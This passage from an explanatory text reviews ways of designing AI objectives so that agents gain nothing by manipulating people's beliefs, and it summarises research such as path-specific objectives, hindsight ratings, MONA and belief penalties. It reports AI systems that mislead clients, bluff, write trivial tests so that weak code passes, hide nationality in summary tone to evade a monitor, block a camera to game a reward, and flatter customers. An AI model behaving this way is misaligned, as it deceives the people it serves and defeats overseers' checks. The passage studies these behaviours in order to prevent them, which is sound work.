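In the bidding game, an experimenter could train one group of agents only to win contracts, and give a second group a bonus for also making the client overestimate them. Before choosing a winner, the client would say how likely it thought each claim was to be true. The experimenter could then remove the bonus and continue training the second group. If those agents started bidding like the first group, the bonus had kept them lying. If they went on misleading the client and winning more contracts, they had probably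 learned from the bonus a way of misleading that the contracts alone were enough to reward.

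## Objectives that remove the reward for manipulation

The simplest way to stop an agent from gaining by changing people's beliefs is to leave those beliefs out of its objective. But a designer may want an agent that avoids disappointing people, or may have no way to measure the agent's work except someone's opinion. The designer then has to keep the beliefs in the objective and change how it uses them.

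The taxi ride is a convenient test for remedies. The traveller has 10 dollars and a guilt sensitivity θ of 2, and her driver expects a tip of 4 dollars. If she keeps quiet, she tips 4 dollars and her utility is 6. If she spends 1 dollar persuading him to expect only 1, she tips 1 dollar and her utility is 8. A remedy should remove that 2-dollar gain without giving her a new reason to treat the driver badly.

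### Fixing the reference belief

If the objective compares the tip with what the driver expected when the passenger got into the taxi, she gains nothing by talking to him during the ride, and she tips 4.

This does not help a driver who already expects too little. If earlier passengers have taught him to expect 1 dollar, she tips 1 dollar. Telling him that most people tip 4 dollars would not add to her guilt, but she would gain nothing from it.

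Fixing the owner's expectation also removes the reward for honest warnings. Before this change, the robot that couldn't lift her boxes scored zero if it warned her. With her expectation fixed at 5, the value of the job, it scores −10 whether it warns her or not, so if a warning takes any effort, it does better to say nothing.

A designer can partly fix this by counting whatever the person ends up with, no matter who provides it. Suppose that once she knows the robot can't lift the boxes, she can hire a neighbour for 2. She is then only 2 short of what she expected, and the robot that warned her scores −4 instead of −10. A robot that can lift the boxes would score −3 for lifting them and −4 for pretending it can't, so it lifts them. But if the neighbour charged only 1, pretending would score −2, and that robot would lie.

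Fixing the reference belief at the start of each ride doesn't prevent manipulation when rides repeat, because each tip determines the next reference belief. Suppose the traveller takes the same taxi every week and the driver always expects what she tipped last time. If she tips nothing once, her utility that week is 10 − 8 = 2, but after that he expects nothing and she gets 10 a week instead of 6. Over three weeks she gets 22 instead of 18.

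The designer could base the objective on a person's initial belief and never update it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a system that always judges its actions by a person's original state of mind, which in the paper's model includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. In one example, Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

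A frozen standard doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave people unchanged. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Periodically updating the standard may not help either, because a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same influence.

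### Scoring against a belief the agent didn't cause

A designer can calculate an agent's reward as if a belief changed for every reason except the agent's influence, rather than holding the belief fixed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and gives a person's political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective counts all the effects of an action except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designer replaces the actual state of that part with the state it would have been in if the agent had taken some default action.

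If the default is to keep quiet, the traveller's utility becomes

10 − cost of talking − t − 2 · max(0, what he would have expected if she had kept quiet − t)

where t is her tip. Talking gains her nothing, as with a fixed belief. But if the dispatcher tells the driver during the ride that guests at this hotel usually tip 2, he would have expected 2 even if she had kept quiet, so she can tip 2 without guilt. A fixed belief would have held her to 4.

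Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it does take the short way. (One would hope for a rescue, but the objective doesn't ask for that.)

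These objectives are hard to apply because the designer has to find out what a person would have believed. Suppose the traveller asks the driver to take a shortcut. A shorter ride saves the driver time, which the objective should count, but it also lowers the tip he expects, which the objective should ignore. To score her request, the designer has to treat the ride as short when working out the driver's time and as long when working out his expectation. No experiment can give the same driver both rides at once, so path-specific effects that unfold over more than one step generally can't be measured by experiment alone, however much data the designer collects. Measuring them requires further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than with real people.

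Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations. The designer can simulate what would have happened under a default policy he trusts, apply a rule about how such beliefs usually change, or hold the belief at its starting value (the fixed reference belief again). As long as the agent's actions don't affect the estimate, all three remove the incentive to control the belief, even if the estimate is wrong. But the error still leaves someone worse off. If the designer wrongly thinks the driver would have expected 1 dollar, the traveller tips him 1 dollar.

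An agent with no incentive to change a belief may still change it by accident. In a simulation of an article recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes without noticeably reducing recommendation accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm.

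This approach also blocks honest influence, which is its main drawback. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested it in two small games. In one, an army is strong 90% of the time and chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an enemy who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. Avoiding an attack is worth 2 to the army, and acting according to its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak) is worth 1. If the enemy attacks only armies that retreat, the army averages 2.9 by always defending and 2.8 by being honest, so an ordinary agent learns to bluff. An agent that ignores its effect on the enemy's decision learns to retreat when weak.

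In the other game, an informed agent reports a number to a partner who bets on it. The agent usually gains if the partner bets correctly, but 10% of the time it gains more if the partner bets wrongly. It can earn only through the partner's decision. When trained with a path-specific objective, the agent learned nothing, although an honest agent would have done well for both of them.

Rewarding a system for approval raises the same problem. Even an honest system earns its reward by improving the reviewer's opinion of its code, so an objective that ignores every effect on her opinion gives the system no reason to write good code. The designer has to define the delicate part more narrowly, for instance as her standards or her mood, and trust that this definition is the right one.

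### Asking people again once they know more

A designer can keep people's opinions in the objective but collect them later, when people are better informed. If a customer rates a shopping assistant right after a conversation, her rating depends on how well she expects her purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. If she gives the rating after using the product, the assistant's promises affect it less.

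Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant much like the one in their *Machine Bullshit* study. Waiting for real purchases to go wrong would be slow and bad for customers, so a larger language model simulated the customer and the result of each decision. It then compared pairs of conversations using those results, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer required. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the assistant can't improve its rating by distorting the simulated result, as long as the simulation doesn't draw on what the assistant said.

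The researchers then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained on either immediate ratings or these hindsight ratings. True utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and zero for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
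| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Customer's rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked the two assistants equally until they found out what they had bought, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served customers better.

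This is good evidence against inflated claims, which buyers test by acting on them and seeing the result. But customers who bought nothing received no further information before they gave their second rating. If an assistant had wrongly discouraged one of them by saying that no product met her needs, she would have left without buying anything and never learned of the mistake.

The taxi driver is in the same position. Suppose he rates the traveller the next morning. If he has learned only that she tipped 1 dollar, as she said she would, he has no complaint. If he has also heard that other guests tip 4 dollars, and the objective uses this better-informed expectation, she gains nothing by persuading him to expect less. So he needs to learn what he could have had as well as what he got, which brings back the problem of estimating something that didn't happen.

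Judging in hindsight also corrects people's beliefs about facts without protecting the standards they judge by. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man, Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. At first he would rate being shown them at −100, but as a believer he rates it at 100. If the system is scored by Bob's final standards, it therefore gains by converting him immediately. If Bob instead rates each step as it happens, the system receives the −100 first, and converting him produces a net gain only from the third step.

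### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone in the second case. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. Under MONA, an action earns only

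its immediate reward + an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later

The overseer must not base this forecast on what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces only steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

The traveller who takes the same taxi every week would stop withholding tips to lower the driver's expectation for later rides, because withholding a tip gives her 2 that week instead of 6. Whether she still talks down his expectation during a ride depends on what the designer counts as a step. If her remark and her tip are separate steps, the remark costs her a dollar and saves her nothing until a later step, so she makes it only if the overseer approves of it. If the whole ride is one step, the remark still gives her 8 instead of 6.

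Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen.
- A language model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, although in the invented data nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, so that it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this.
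- An agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. By blocking the camera with another box, it could score twice.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released data for a neural-network version of the camera game and confirmed the original figures, but did not repeat the full training. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the job as intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time.

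The MONA agent in those results had a perfect overseer. Heath also tried replacing the overseer with a simple model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. His best agent never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. Most of his results also come from single runs, so it is still unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

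In hindsight training the evaluator sees what happened, whereas under MONA she doesn't. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a separate, frozen model made from the summaries, the loan model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. They conclude that forecasts are safer than hindsight for systems much more capable than people. But they accept that MONA can't stop a system from telling people what they want to hear in a single reply, a fault that hindsight training reduced. Hindsight therefore seems better for advice that a customer can check by using what she buys, and MONA for long tasks in which an early step can corrupt a later evaluation.

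An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. It also misses good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. In early 2025, Farquhar's team thought AI systems at the time probably didn't need MONA.

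A short horizon can even encourage manipulation whose harms come later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's interest now but destroys his trust afterwards. Softened news follows the same pattern if a reassuring answer adds 30 to a patient's rating today but takes 40 off next month's. An agent that counts only today's rating will give the reassurance. Under MONA, it will withhold the reassurance only if the overseer foresees the patient's disappointment and lowers the agent's reward to account for it.

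### Penalising false beliefs

All these remedies change which belief the objective uses or when. A more direct approach is to penalize the agent for leaving people with false beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception by the error in a listener's beliefs, and penalized that error when training a model to play a seller describing a house. On a scale from 0 to 1, the listener's error was 0.11 with their best model and 0.49 with a standard version of the same model. The best model was also less successful at the seller's task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. They don't consider this a significant loss, and results varied widely between conversations. Still, a lower score is what one would expect if some of the standard model's success came from misleading buyers.

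Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, which takes less compute, reduced the error to 0.25 and left success at 0.52. Prompting a model to be truthful was unreliable. A much larger model prompted this way left listeners with an error of 0.75.

Sahbane and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which they call shielding. Before the agent adopts a more rewarding policy, a program checks every possible situation for deception. It rejects the policy if the agent means to influence the other player's decision and that player holds a false belief that the agent doesn't share. The agent learned the best honest policy in both of their games, including the one where it had learned nothing under the path-specific objective. But the method needs an honest policy to start from, and checking every situation is practical only in very small games.

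Neither remedy protects the taxi driver from a low expectation that comes true. Suppose the objective penalises the gap between his expectation and the tip. If the traveller says she will tip 1 dollar, the driver believes her, and she then tips 1 dollar, the gap is zero and she still gets her 8. The shield would also allow the announcement, because it comes true and so isn't deceptive. These rules would stop her only if she gave a false reason, such as that nobody at her hotel tips more than a dollar.

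Penalizing an agent for the gap between what someone believes and what is true can make the agent behave worse. If a driver expects a 1 dollar tip and his passenger was going to surprise him with 4 dollars, the gap is 3 dollars, and she can close it by tipping less. A designer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to beliefs about facts that the agent can't change, such as whether a house has a garage, but the penalty then doesn't cover beliefs about what the agent will do.

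Belief penalties are better suited to inflated approval and softened news, where the belief is false. But the designer has to know the truth to measure the error, and an evaluator who also knew it wouldn't overrate the work. So developers would have to train on cases where they know the answer and hope the honesty carries over to cases where they don't.

### Setting a standard or a floor

The traveller's announcement works because the objective asks only whether the driver got what he expected. A designer could ask instead whether he got what he was entitled to. If that is 4 dollars, her utility is

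10 − cost of talking − t − 2 · max(0, 4 − t)

and she tips 4 whatever he expects. This also helps the driver whom earlier passengers taught to expect 1 dollar, which a fixed reference belief did not.

A floor is a less demanding rule, under which the traveller may still respond to the driver's expectation but must tip at least a minimum amount. If the floor is 3 dollars and she talks his expectation down to 1 dollar, she must still tip 3. After paying for the talk she has 6 dollars left, the same as if she had kept quiet. A floor of 2 dollars would leave her with 7, so she would still talk. A floor therefore removes the incentive only if it is close enough to what people would otherwise expect.

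When a system is rewarded for approval, its work can be checked in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of it, such as with tests the system never sees. Wen and colleagues' models misled people less when the reward depended on correct answers. When the problem is withheld bad news, a right to information could help, such as a rule that patients receive their test results within a week, whatever their doctor thinks they can bear. Minimum standards for outcomes don't help there on their own, because a doctor can give the right treatment and still mislead the patient about his chances.

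Someone has to decide what people are entitled to. If users decide, they have a reason to claim too much, as they do when an agent responds to their stated expectations. If a contract decides, which seems fairer, an agent that helps negotiate it can persuade the user to expect less before she signs. If a company or a regulator decides, there is an incentive to persuade the company or regulator instead. Lowering the standard tip from 4 dollars to 1 would save a company 3 million dollars over a million rides, so it could afford to spend far more on persuading the regulator than any traveller would spend on persuading a driver.

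Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing one standard as the correct one is a moral decision that can't be settled mathematically. They propose a rule based on the affected person's own possible views, under which every version of the person that the system could bring about must consider the system's behaviour at least as good as its doing nothing. If doing nothing means keeping quiet and tipping 4 dollars, the rule forbids the traveller's talk, because the driver would rather have 4 dollars than 1 both before and after the talk. The rule would allow the robot's warning about the boxes, which leaves the owner better off whatever she had expected.

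The rule is so cautious that the system may do nothing in Bob's case, because his two selves disagree completely about conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and found that each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be very useful.

The table shows how each remedy affects the three main distortions. Apart from the results for hindsight ratings and belief penalties, most of the entries are inferences from the formulas.

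| Remedy | Lowered expectations | Inflated approval | Softened news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the reference belief | Removes the gain within one encounter, but not across several | Little help, because the evaluator forms her opinion after the work | Little help, because the person's feelings follow the report |
| Ignore effects that pass through the belief | Removes the gain if the designer can estimate the belief without the agent's influence | Removes the gain, but may also remove the reward for good work | Removes the gain, but also the reward for informing people |
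| Ask again in hindsight | Helps only if people learn what they could have had | Helps, as the shopping experiment showed | Helps if the truth comes out before the rating |
| Limit how far ahead the agent plans | Stops plans that take several steps, but not a single remark | Stops tampering over several steps, but not a single flattering reply | May make it worse unless the overseer foresees the disappointment |
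| Penalise false beliefs | Stops false excuses, but not low expectations that come true | Helps where the designer knows the facts | Helps where the designer knows the facts |
| Set a standard or a floor | Removes the gain if the standard is high enough and the agent can't influence it | Helps if someone can check the work independently | Helps only if the standard includes a right to the facts |
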